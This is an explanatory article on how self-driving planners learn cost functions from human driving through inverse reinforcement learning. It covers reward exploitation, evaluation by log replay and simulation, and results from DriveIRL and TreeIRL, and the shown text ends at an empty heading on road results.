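# Inverse reinforcement learning and reward exploitation in self-driving planners

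## How a self-driving planner chooses what to do

The planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. Many planners score each possible manoeuvre and choose the one with the best score. The scoring rule is called a cost function if lower scores are better, or a reward function if higher scores are better, and reversing the sign converts one into the other. Engineers can write the rule by hand or infer it from recordings of people driving. The second approach, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), aims to find a reward function under which the recorded driving scores well, or is at least likely. Both approaches produce an imperfect measure of good driving, so a system that searches hard for high scores may find manoeuvres that score well but that its designers would reject. Researchers call this reward exploitation, or reward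 hacking.

### What goes in and what comes out

Software upstream of the planner turns camera and laser data into a list of tracked road users with their positions and speeds, and usually forecasts where each will go. The planner takes that list, a map, the route and the car's own speed, and returns a trajectory, which is a timed sequence of future positions and speeds. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a research benchmark in which a separate controller then converts the trajectory into motion that a real car could perform.

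The car follows only the start of each trajectory before the planner replaces it with a new one. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose planner runs about ten times a second, while its lower-level flight controller runs about two hundred times a second.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is 50 metres behind a slower car doing a steady 15 metres per second. The faster car's planner has three candidates for the next eight seconds. It can brake gently at once and settle 37.5 metres behind. It can hold its speed for six seconds, then brake and settle 15 metres behind. Or it can brake hard to 10 metres per second and drop far back. A real planner compares many more candidates.

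### Four ways of making the choice

Traditionally, an engineer hand-tunes a cost by choosing measured properties of a trajectory, called features, and giving each a weight. For the approach to the slower car, the cost could be the sum of 0.1 for every metre short of the 160 the car would cover at full speed, 1 for each unit of peak braking, and a gap weight for each second by which the final gap falls below two seconds of travel.

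| Candidate | Distance covered | Peak braking | Final gap | Cost, gap weight 5 | Cost, gap weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a long gap | 132.5 m | 1 m/s² | 2.5 s | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Close up | 155 m | 2.5 m/s² | 1 s | 8 | 3.5 |
| Brake hard | 90 m | 5 m/s² | 8 s | 12 | 12 |

The planner keeps its distance when the gap weight is 5 and tailgates when it is 0.5. The behavior changes at 0.75, but an engineer could not identify this threshold from the number alone.

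A real planner has to balance more than three features. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car, and notes that the right balance may differ between regions. *SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) calls engineering such a cost function complex and time-consuming. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018), based on work on the Apollo driving platform, reports that tuning took substantial human effort in simulation and on the road, and got harder as traffic situations grew more complicated.

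Imitation learning trains a planner to copy human driving instead of using a cost function. It learns from demonstrations, which are recorded stretches of human driving. nuPlan contains 1,282 hours of driving by people instructed to drive naturally and safely. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains a neural network to output what the human did in the same situation. The result is a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. If most of the recorded drivers kept a long gap behind slower cars, the policy will too, without anyone having to specify how much a gap is worth.

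Small errors compound in a cloned policy. If it brakes slightly late, it ends up a little closer to the car ahead than the human drivers did, then closer still, until it is eight metres from the bumper and has hardly any examples of how a person gets out of that position. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift, meaning that the situations the policy meets on the road are no longer those it trained on.

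Reinforcement learning deals with that problem by letting the policy make its own mistakes. The policy drives in a simulator, receives a reward for what happens, and changes to increase the total reward it can expect. Over many simulated approaches to a leading car, it would try closing the gap, sometimes hit the car when it brakes, and learn how much distance to keep. This gives it practice in awkward positions that no demonstrator reached. But someone must still supply the reward, which brings back the tuning problem, and a simulator good enough to learn from.

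IRL keeps the cost function but learns its weights from demonstrations. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng gave driving as their example of a task where the trade-offs between aims are hard to write down but easy for an expert to demonstrate. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the appeal of IRL with a trip across a city. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, while a learned reward might capture the driver's preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which still applies at junctions the driver never visited.

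In the approach to the slower car, IRL would look for weights that make the planner choose the long gap, as the humans did. With the other two weights fixed, any gap weight above 0.75 does this. The demonstrations alone don't determine whether the weight should be 1 or 50, and IRL methods differ mainly in how they choose among the weights that fit.

Engineers adopted learned weights for practical reasons. *Data Driven Prediction Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (2020), also from work on Apollo, describes manual tuning as too inefficient for large deployments and reports that automatic tuning improved efficiency by roughly 400% in a new area. Such methods assume, as the paper states, that human trajectories are optimal in a statistical sense once the unsafe ones are removed, so someone has to decide which ones are unsafe.

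These methods mix freely. A common hybrid uses classical search to generate the candidates and a learned model to score them.

### Testing a planner against recordings

An easy way to test a planner is open-loop evaluation, which gives it a recorded scene and measures how far its trajectory lies from the human driver's. The planner's output never moves the car, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the car followed it. If the recorded driver closed up on the slower car, a planner that keeps the long gap finishes 22.5 metres from the human's position and scores worse, even though many passengers would prefer its ride.

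In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives in simulation, and each decision changes what it faces next. Distance from the recording is then of little use as a measure, so nuPlan uses a hand-weighted driving score instead. Time to collision and progress each have a weight of 5, keeping to the speed limit has 4, and comfort has 2. An at-fault collision can multiply the total by zero.

Closed-loop testing needs other road users, and the easiest source is the recording itself. In log replay, every other vehicle repeats its recorded motion whatever the planner does. This is realistic as long as the planner does exactly what the human did. Suppose a third car stayed 20 metres behind the human who closed up, covering 155 metres in the recording. If the scene is replayed with a planner that chooses the long gap, the third car still covers 155 metres, but the planner's car covers only 132.5, so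 the third car hits the more cautious vehicle from behind.

Bergamini and colleagues, then at Lyft's self-driving division, measured the effect by testing one imitation-trained planner under log replay and again in SimNet, a simulator in which a neural network steers the other vehicles so that they can react. Rear collisions fell from 60 under log replay to 2 in SimNet. Some of the 60 were artefacts of replay, in which the planner slowed slightly and the replayed car behind did not react. In others, the planner had made a real error by failing to move at a green light.

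In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replayed the recorded traffic around a self-driving car in 2,636 scenarios where the car departs from the recording, and found a collision in 83.46% of them. They had selected these scenarios to create conflicts, so the result shows that log replay can fail badly but is only weak evidence of how often it does.

NuPlan partly fixes this by replacing the replayed vehicles with ones that follow simple rules to keep their distance from whatever is in front. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too hard to model. A simulator's errors affect training as well as testing, because a planner trained there also learns from them. Under log replay, for example, it learns that slowing down leads to being hit.

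### When a good score means bad driving

The reward that a system optimises is a proxy for what its designers want. Reward exploitation happens when the system scores highly on the proxy by driving in a way the designers would reject. Suppose they want the behaviour that a gap weight of 5 produces, but the planner's weight is 0.5. The planner then tailgates, and this driving scores well under its cost function.

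*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the idea formally. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies where the first scores higher under the proxy and the second scores higher under the true reward. The weights 0.5 and 5 form such a pair, since closing up scores higher under one and hanging back scores higher under the other.

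The condition is very easy to meet. Gap weights of 5 and 2 both rank the long gap first, closing up second and hard braking last, so they look interchangeable for a planner that must pick one of the three. But a policy that flips a coin between the long gap and hard braking has an average cost of 7.875 under either weight, while closing up costs 8 under the first weight and 5 under the second. The coin flip is therefore better than closing up under the first weight and worse under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies that may randomise, the only pairs of rewards that don't meet the condition are those that rank every policy identically and those in which one reward is constant. With a finite list of policies, there are always less trivial pairs that don't meet it.

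They suggest that learned rewards, including those from IRL, are perhaps best treated as aids to training a policy rather than as specifications to optimise. They rightly concede that their strict definition weakens this point, because it counts a pair as hackable if optimisation could make things worse. Whether optimisation actually makes things worse for a given planner depends on which trajectories it considers and how hard it searches.

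*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold for reward hacking. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, which is the behaviour already in use. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. In the paper's traffic example, the base policy is typical human driving, so a planner that optimises the proxy is hacking its reward if it earns less true reward than typical human drivers do.

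Research on driving planners describes several different faults as exploitation, and they need different fixes. One is a wrong score, caused by a bad weight or a missing feature, as with the planner that tailgates when its gap weight is 0.5. Knox and colleagues warn in particular against rewarding behaviour that only correlates with good driving, because strong optimisation can increase that reward at the expense of everything else.

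The score can also be right while the predictions behind it are wrong. If the gap weight is back at 5 but the forecast places the slower car 15 metres further along after eight seconds than it will really be, the predicted gap after closing up is two seconds and the gap penalty disappears. Closing up then has a total penalty of 3, against 3.75 for keeping the long gap, so the planner tailgates again, and no change to the gap weight will fix it. Gammelli and colleagues observe that optimisers naturally exploit such errors, because they favour plans that score well even when the score is based on a mistake. Planners can exploit errors in simulators too. Karnchanachari and colleagues say that NuPlan passes every trajectory through a controller partly to prevent cheating. Without one, an entrant could submit motion that no car can perform.

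A planner trained only by imitation has no driving reward to exploit, but it can exploit regularities in its training data. The planner that Bergamini and colleagues tested would not set off at a junction while the cars around it stood still. In the recordings, neighbouring cars usually start moving when the light changes, so their movement predicts what the human driver will do nearly as well as the light does. Log replay did not reveal the fault, because the replayed cars always set off as they had in the recordings. The planner was too passive in 32 cases in log replay and 124 in SimNet. In some of the SimNet cases, the planner and the simulated cars may have been waiting for each other, since the simulated cars had also learned by imitation and Bergamini and colleagues confirmed that they had the same habit.

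Training a planner on human driving therefore raises two questions. The first is which errors in a learned cost, a forecast or a set of recordings the planner exploits in practice, and how much bad driving results. The second is whether the planner should aim only to match the demonstrated reward level, which is the average total that human drivers reach under a given reward function. People tailgate, speed and disagree about how much room to leave, so their average may not be safe, or stable for long enough to train towards.

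## Inferring a cost function from recorded driving

An engineer who uses IRL still chooses which features of a trajectory count, and the recordings determine only their weights. The reward for a trajectory τ is usually a linear function, r(τ) = w·f(τ), which multiplies each feature value in f(τ) by its weight in w and adds the results. To find w, a learning program compares the trajectory the human drove with others the human could have driven. Methods differ in which alternatives they use and how they define a good fit.

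### Matching the human's average features

Abbeel and Ng score each moment of driving from 0 to 1 on features such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. They add up each feature's scores over a whole drive, counting later moments slightly less, and average the totals over many drives. They call the resulting list of averages the feature expectations, μ. Because the reward is linear, a policy's expected total reward is w·μ. Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same expected total whatever the weights are, so a planner can do as well as the human by matching the human's μ, without anyone knowing the human's weights.

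The match need not be exact. Write μ_P for the planner and μ_H for the human, and suppose that the distance between them is at most ε and that w has length at most 1. The difference in total reward is w·(μ_P − μ_H), and a dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths, so

|w·μ_P − w·μ_H| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_P − μ_H‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose the human averages 0.90 on progress and 0.20 on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), while the planner averages 0.87 and 0.24. These two pairs of averages are 0.05 apart. If the human's weights are (0.6, −0.8), the planner's reward is exactly 0.05 lower than the human's. If the human cares only about progress, with weights (1, 0), it is 0.03 lower. No weights of length 1 or less produce a gap bigger than 0.05. Under such weights, a planner this close to the human also can't have a reward more than 0.05 higher.

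The guarantee concerns averages, so a planner can meet it and still drive oddly. If the feature is the gap to the car ahead, a driver who always leaves two seconds matches a planner that leaves one second on half its trips and three seconds on the rest, because both average two seconds. An engineer can rule this out by choosing a different feature, such as the number of seconds by which the gap falls below two. That feature averages zero for the driver and half a second for the planner.

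Missing features are harder to deal with. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward contains something the features can't express, the planner may fall short of the human by an amount proportional to the size of the missing part. A planner with no feature for the distance to cyclists could match the human on every feature it does have and still pass cyclists too closely.

### Choosing weights by the widest margin

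Three candidate trajectories, each described by its progress and jerk, illustrate maximum-margin learning. A (0.9, 0.2) makes good progress smoothly, B (1.0, 0.8) gets a little further with a rough ride, and C (0.4, 0.1) is slow. The human drove A. Many weight vectors w score A highest, and maximum-margin learning picks the one that gives A the largest lead over the next-best trajectory. With w limited to length 1, this is about (0.76, −0.65), which scores A 0.31 higher than both B and C.

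Abbeel and Ng apply this idea to whole policies. Their program starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the human outscores it by the most. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy under those weights. The program repeats these two steps, each time looking for weights under which the human outscores every policy found so far. It stops when no weights give the human a lead of more than ε over all of them.

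The method produces a list of policies. A person can test them and pick one, or the program can draw one at random at the start of each drive, with probabilities that bring the average features close to the human's. Abbeel and Ng applied the method to simulated highway driving.

They also proved how many demonstrations are enough. With twelve features, their formula shows that about 14,800 recorded drives are enough to keep the error within a tenth of the largest possible total reward, with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and later work on driving has used far fewer.

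Maximum-margin learning works poorly when drivers are inconsistent. If a driver chooses among the same three candidate trajectories every morning and usually picks A but sometimes B, no single set of weights can score each day's choice better than the alternatives by a margin. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, cite this problem with imperfect demonstrations as a reason to use the maximum-entropy method instead.

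### Treating the human's choice as a probability

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a probabilistic approach. In the form that driving researchers use, the human picks a trajectory τ with probability

P(τ) = exp r(τ) / Σ exp r(τ′),

where the sum runs over all the trajectories τ′ available. Better trajectories are more likely, but worse ones still happen. Many distributions would reproduce the human's average features. This one has the highest entropy, which means that it assumes as little as possible beyond that match.

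Learning then adjusts w to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose the weights start at (1, −1), so that reward is progress minus jerk.

| Candidate | Progress | Jerk | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the human's choice) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.01 | 0.44 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.29 |

The logarithm of A's probability is w·f(A) − log Σ exp(w·f(τ′)). Its gradient, which gives the direction to move the weights, is f(A) − Σ P(τ′) f(τ′), or the human's features minus the average features weighted by the model's probabilities. Average progress is 0.44 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 1.0 + 0.29 × 0.4, or about 0.78, and average jerk, calculated the same way, is about 0.33. The gradient is therefore about (0.12, −0.13). The human made more progress with less jerk than the average, so the update raises the reward for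 progress and the penalty for jerk. Adding the full gradient to the weights gives (1.12, −1.13) and raises A's probability from 0.44 to 0.45.

With only this one choice to learn from, the weights would grow without limit, because larger weights keep pushing A's probability towards one. They stop growing when the human's choices vary. If the human picks A seven times in ten, B twice and C once, the weights settle at about (4.5, −2.8), where the model's probabilities are exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The gradient is zero there, so the model's average features equal the human's. Maximum-entropy IRL therefore also matches features, and the size of the weights reflects how consistently the human chose.

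But that match holds only for a planner that picks at random with these probabilities. Most planners take the best-scoring candidate, which here is always A. Driving A every time gets a reward of about 3.45 under the learned reward function, while the human's mixture of choices averages 3.00. The higher reward is an improvement only if the learned reward function is right.

### Replacing the sum with a sample

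The sum in the formula includes a term for every trajectory the car could follow. Computing it is manageable for route choice because a road map has a limited number of segments and junctions. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) learned the route preferences of more than 25 taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of driving, and used them to predict a driver's next turn, route and destination. A planner that controls speed and steering has infinitely many trajectories to choose from, so researchers generate a limited set of candidates and sum over only those. DriveIRL and TreeIRL, which have driven real cars, also score generated candidates with a learned reward.

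Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, generate candidate trajectories in stages. A search finds collision-free paths, a simulated steering controller smooths them, and the program then combines each path with different speeds. At a junction, it generates separate speeds for giving way and for going first.

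The choice of candidates affects the learned weights even when the human's driving stays the same. If the sampler in the worked example never proposes C, the gradient at the starting weights becomes (−0.04, −0.23). The human is now slow by comparison, so learning lowers the reward for progress. If the sampler never proposes B, the gradient is (0.20, 0.04), and learning reduces the penalty for jerk because the only alternative left is smoother than the human's driving.

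Duplicates affect the sum too, because ten near-copies of B count ten times. Wu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the range of feature values into bins and resampling so that each bin holds roughly the same number of candidates. In free driving, resampling cut the average distance from the human's trajectory from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. In merging traffic, it raised the probability of the human's trajectories but slightly increased the distance, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres.

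They also admit only collision-free paths, reasoning that human drivers rule out collisions too. This makes sampling efficient, but the program never compares the human's driving with a crash, so the learned weights contain little information about how bad a crash would be. A planner that considers riskier candidates needs a separate check.

In Rosbach and colleagues' planner, the current reward helps determine the candidates, because the planner builds trajectories step by step and discards low-scoring branches as it goes. It then uses the surviving candidates closest to the human's path as the demonstration. These candidates were 7% closer to the human's path when learning started from an expert-tuned reward than when it started from random weights.

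Log replay can also distort the sample because a replayed car doesn't react when a candidate cuts in front of it. The two collide, and the program discards a manoeuvre that people do perform. Huang, Lv and Wu (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect by learning a separate reward for each of 100 drivers, with and without reactions from the surrounding cars. Without reactions, the model's error was lower on its training data (1.433 metres against 1.494) but higher on other clips (1.876 against 1.816). The differences are small but consistent with their explanation that missing candidates bias the sum towards the training data.

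### Results on real driving

Most tests of these methods are open-loop, so they show whether the weights reproduce human choices, but not whether a car using them would drive well.

Wu and colleagues used recordings from two roundabouts in the United States. They trained on 80 trajectories and tested on 33 for free driving, and trained on 150 pairs of interacting cars and tested on 83 for merging. They compared four versions of maximum-entropy IRL that differ in how they estimate the sum, at the original sites and on roads with a different layout. The distances in the table are averages along the trajectory.

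| Estimate of the sum | Free driving, same site | Free driving, new roads | Merging, same site | Merging, new roads | Training time, free driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | 0.21 m | 0.74 m | 0.066 m | 0.072 m | 6 min |
| Best trajectory only | 0.29 m | 0.89 m | 0.14 m | 0.17 m | 1,800 min |
| Approximation around the human's trajectory | 0.23 m | 0.90 m | 0.14 m | 0.16 m | 60 min |
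| Samples from a neural network, which also learns its own features | 3.73 m | 46.70 m | 1.53 m | 4.69 m | 40 min |

The sampling method performs best in every comparison. The neural network performs poorly, but Wu and colleagues suggest that the training sets were too small for it, so this result is weak evidence about neural networks in general.

In merging traffic, the learned weight is 1 for acceleration, and 0.022 and 0.007 for the two features that measure distance to the other car. Wu and colleagues conclude that people care most about acceleration. The small distance weights do not show that drivers hardly mind near misses, because the sampler had already removed the paths that led to collisions, and each weight also depends on how its feature is scaled.

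*Driving with Style*, from Volkswagen and the Technical University of Darmstadt, compares learned cost-function weights with weights chosen by an expert. Rosbach and colleagues recorded a person driving a prototype car, then replayed the recordings to a planner that scores about 4,000 candidate plans at a time on twelve features. After every planning cycle, they put the simulated car back where the human had been. Learning reduced the average distance from the human's path by 73% on straight roads and 43% on bends when it started from random weights, and by 22% and 4% when it started from the expert's weights.

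The second pair of figures is the fairer measure of what learning adds to manual tuning, and it shows almost no gain on bends. Even the 22% is somewhat too favorable to the method, because the expert had tuned one reward for general driving while the program learned separate rewards for straights and bends. Rosbach and colleagues also switched off the detection of other road users, so the experiment concerns driving style on an otherwise empty road.

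*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that generates 10 to 30 candidate trajectories, predicts how other road users will respond to each, and scores the results on speed, comfort, distance to other vehicles and predicted collisions. Huang and colleagues trained the weights for these criteria on 10,564 examples from Waymo's public dataset and tested them on 2,246. They report that the planner chose much more human-like trajectories with learned weights than with hand-tuned ones, and that the maximum-entropy method of learning the weights was only marginally better than the maximum-margin method.

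They also compared the whole planner with others by taking its three most probable trajectories and measuring how far the nearest one ended from the recorded position. The planner's error was 2.78 metres, against 7.59 for a rule-based driver model, though the comparison is uneven because the rule-based model produced only one trajectory. A neural network that scored the same candidates without a linear cost had an error of 2.91 metres, so restricting the cost to a weighted sum of readable features did not reduce accuracy here.

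Huang and colleagues learned only from the vehicle labelled as the self-driving car in each scene, because those recordings contain no aggressive or unsafe behaviour. They treat the recordings as human driving, but it is unclear from the label how much of the driving a person did.

All of these experiments assume that one set of weights fits every demonstrator. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the result is an average over the people in the dataset. Huang, Lv and Wu tested the assumption on rush-hour traffic on a Californian motorway, using the same best-of-three measure. Separate weights for each driver gave an average error of 1.745 metres, against 2.306 for shared weights and 3.596 for a rule-based model. Some of the gain from separate weights probably comes from testing on driving that was also used for training. The researchers cut 50 five-second clips from 50 to 70 seconds of each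 person's driving, so the clips must overlap, and a test clip can share several seconds with a training clip. The shared weights did not have this advantage because they were tested on other drivers.

### Many rewards explain the same driving

Even perfect recordings of a consistent driver aren't enough to determine the driver's reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good.

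Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same constant to the reward at every moment does not change the ranking of policies. Multiplication changes the probabilities under the maximum-entropy formula, but the best-scoring candidate stays the same.

Shaping is a less obvious way to change the reward without changing the best policy. Suppose an engineer adds 1 to the reward for each metre per second of speed the car gains and subtracts 1 for each it loses. On a trip that starts and ends at a standstill, the additions and subtractions cancel, so every such trip keeps its old total. They don't cancel for a planner that looks only eight seconds ahead, so it will now favour trajectories that end at high speed.

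Different rewards can favour the same choices in the recordings but different ones elsewhere. Weights of (1, −1) and (0.5, −2) both rank A first among the three candidates. At a junction where the planner must choose between D (0.8, 0.3) and E (0.3, 0.1), the first weights give D 0.5 and E 0.2, so the car goes. The second give D −0.2 and E −0.05, so it creeps. Knowing how often the human picked each of A, B and C would help to separate these weights, but it wouldn't help with a feature on which the candidates never differed, because the gradient for that feature's weight is always zero. Wu and colleagues and Huang, Liu and colleagues all add a penalty on large weights, which pulls such a weight towards zero, so the planner ignores the feature when it meets a situation where it matters.

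Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask which reward to use in a new setting when only demonstrations are available. One existing method takes any reward that fits the demonstrations, which works if that reward happens to be the right one. Another chooses the policy whose worst result across all the rewards that fit is least bad, which they consider potentially too cautious and generally hard to compute. They instead average over the rewards that fit, and prove that the policy with the best average result is the one optimal under the average reward, or centroid.

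The centroid is an average, so it depends on how much weight each reward gets. Equal weighting doesn't treat all policies equally, because more of the rewards between −1 and 1 favour some policies than favour others. Lazzati and Metelli adjust the range so that every policy gets an equal share in the setting where the expert acted. For an expert who always acts optimally, the centroid is then 1 for the action the expert took in each situation and 0 for any other action. Under the maximum-entropy model, it is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action.

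The average reward favours copying the expert. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the direction controls in simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, the resulting policies still tended to replay the expert's actions. In Gammelli and colleagues' city trip, such a reward would favour repeating the driver's right turn but not taking faster roads elsewhere.

Linear driving rewards avoid this problem because the engineer assumes that a short list of features matters and that the same weights apply everywhere. This assumption allows the driver's preferences to be applied at junctions that no demonstrator visited. The roundabout results are consistent with this explanation. The three methods with hand-chosen features stayed within a metre of the human on new roads, while the network that learned its own features was off by 46.70 metres in free driving. But there were only 80 training trajectories,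 so the results can't show whether a network given much more data would still need the engineer's list.

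## Learned trajectory scoring on real cars

Motional, a self-driving company, has tested two IRL planners on public roads in Las Vegas. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, which the paper presents as the first IRL planner to drive a car in dense city traffic. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes DriveIRL's successor. Both planners generate a list of candidate trajectories, and a neural network trained on human driving picks one. They differ mainly in how they generate the list.

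### How DriveIRL chooses

In a typical scene, DriveIRL generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories. Each follows the route at a constant acceleration between −5 m/s² (hard braking) and 1.5 m/s². If the car has drifted from the centre of its lane, the candidates curve smoothly back to it.

A safety filter then removes candidates that could lead to a collision. It assumes that the car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s² from the start. The filter keeps the candidate if the gap to the vehicle ahead never falls below 1.5 metres. If these assumptions hold, the car can always stop safely.

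The rule is strict in heavy traffic. Suppose the car and the one ahead are both doing 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A candidate that holds this speed passes only if the gap is at least about 21 metres, or about two seconds of travel. If another car cuts in 8 metres ahead at the same speed, only candidates that brake at about 2.3 m/s² or harder pass. A human driver might ease off the accelerator and let the gap grow.

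A small network with about 88,700 parameters scores the remaining candidates. It takes six features, adjusts each in light of the others, and turns each into a number between −1 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the last step is still linear, but the network learns how much worse a two-second time to collision is than a three-second one. Because each number is bounded, an imminent crash can lower the total only by a fixed amount. Good values on other features could outweigh that, so a separate filter makes sense.

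Phan-Minh and colleagues retrained the network with one feature missing at a time and tested each version, without the filter, on 1,000 scenarios under log replay.

| Feature removed | What it measures | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.840 |
| Time to collision | Seconds until the car would hit another road user, up to four | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.790 |
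| Car-following information | Gap to the vehicle ahead and the speeds of both | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.817 |
| Maximum jerk | Roughest change in acceleration | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.825 |
| Maximum lateral acceleration | Sideways force in bends | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.821 |
| Past coupling | Fit between the candidate and the last second of driving | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.697 |
| Speed limit | Speed relative to the limit | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.809 |

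Removing time to collision raises the collision rate from 0.001 to 0.055, or from about 1 to 55 of the thousand scenarios. The other collision rates differ by a few scenarios at most, too little to rank the remaining features on safety. Past coupling matters most for comfort, because without it successive plans may not join smoothly.

### The training label and its limits

The maximum-entropy loss requires one candidate to be labeled as the human's choice, but the human's exact trajectory is never among the candidates. Both planners therefore exclude candidates that collide with other road users and treat the remaining candidate nearest to the human's trajectory as the human's choice.

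The exclusion is necessary because the candidate nearest to the human's safe trajectory can itself be unsafe. Suppose the human stops one metre behind a queue, one candidate stops 1.2 metres further forward, and another stops two metres further back. The first candidate is nearer but hits the queue, so the second gets the label. When Phan-Minh and colleagues allowed possibly unsafe labels, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.036.

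Another experiment used the human's actual trajectory as the label. The comfort score fell from 0.840 to 0.553 and the collision rate rose to 0.012. The paper's explanation is that the recorded trajectory comes from a different distribution than the candidates and isn't available when the car has to choose. The network can presumably learn to tell a recording from a generated curve without learning much about good driving.

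The DriveIRL dataset contains about 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas, cut into 182,032 eleven-second scenarios, with three fifths used for training. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed scenarios with lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow traffic. They also randomly shifted the car's starting position, heading and speed during training so the network would learn to recover from small errors. Without these shifts, the tailgating rate rose from 0.015 to 0.055.

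This kind of label marks the best candidate but doesn't measure how bad the others are. A candidate that stops half a metre too early and one that runs into the queue both count only as wrong, so the network has to learn the difference from patterns across many scenes. The labelling also excludes candidates that make contact but not those that come close, so if the human tailgates, the labelled candidate usually will too. If every candidate is poor, the network is still trained to choose the least poor one.

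Sometimes the human's later driving also depends on events nobody could have predicted, such as a light turning green. Tomov and colleagues found that such cases disrupted training on long trajectories. For TreeIRL, they gave less weight to errors further in the future. They also gave speed errors five times the weight, which improved car-following and comfort.

### Better candidates through search

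By 2025, DriveIRL used a different generator, which produced smooth trajectories to a fixed set of distances ahead. Tomov and colleagues report that most of these candidates braked or accelerated too much for the scene, and sometimes every candidate was unsuitable. TreeIRL replaces this generator with Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used to look ahead. The search builds a tree of possible action sequences and spends more time on the branches that have scored well so far.

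TreeIRL plans eight seconds ahead in half-second steps. At each step, it can choose one of five values of jerk between −2 and 2 m/s³, which gives 5¹⁶, or about 153 billion, possible sequences. The search samples these in 400 iterations, each of which follows the tree to an untried action and then simulates the remaining seconds with a simple car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model. The resulting reward updates the value of every action along that path. After the last iteration, TreeIRL completes 100 of the more frequently visited branches with the same formula and sends them to the scoring network.

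Tomov and colleagues used the simple formula for speed, because they wanted a new plan at least every 100 milliseconds. The version they chose took 10 milliseconds, while the slowest, which used a network trained by reinforcement learning throughout the search, took 912. Unlike DriveIRL's generator, the search uses forecasts of other vehicles, so it can slow down for a likely cut-in before the other car is in the lane.

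Engineers wrote a reward by hand to guide the search, penalising jerk, acceleration, departures from the speed limit, small gaps and collisions. TreeIRL therefore still uses the kind of hand-tuned reward that IRL was meant to replace, but only to find plausible candidate trajectories. A network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving then picks the one that looks most human.

Hand-written rewards are easy to get slightly wrong. In the published formula, the penalty for hitting a leading vehicle is proportional to the square of the difference in speed, and the penalty for a small gap stops once the two cars overlap. A trajectory that overlaps the leading car and exactly matches its speed therefore incurs neither penalty. It would incur heavy penalties before reaching that position, so the loophole may never matter in practice.

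### Results in simulation

Tomov and colleagues compared four planners under log replay: the search alone, DriveIRL, DriveIRL with its filter, and TreeIRL. They used 7,051 scenarios from Las Vegas and separately examined 134 difficult ones in which another car abruptly cuts in. They counted only collisions that the planner could have avoided by slowing down.

| Measure | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
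|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate, all scenarios | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Progress compared with the human | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Comfort score, all scenarios | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Average distance from the human | 3.82 m | 3.53 m | 3.56 m | 3.75 m |
| Collision rate, hard cut-ins | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Comfort score, hard cut-ins | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

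The planners differ little in safety on the full set. Both versions of DriveIRL stay closer to the human's path than TreeIRL does, even though TreeIRL's network picks the most human-like candidate it receives.

The hard cut-ins are more informative. In these scenarios, both the filter and TreeIRL, which combines search and scoring, roughly halve the collision rate. The filter's rate is slightly lower (0.16 versus 0.19), but the difference is only about four scenarios, and TreeIRL gives a much smoother ride.

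### Results on the road

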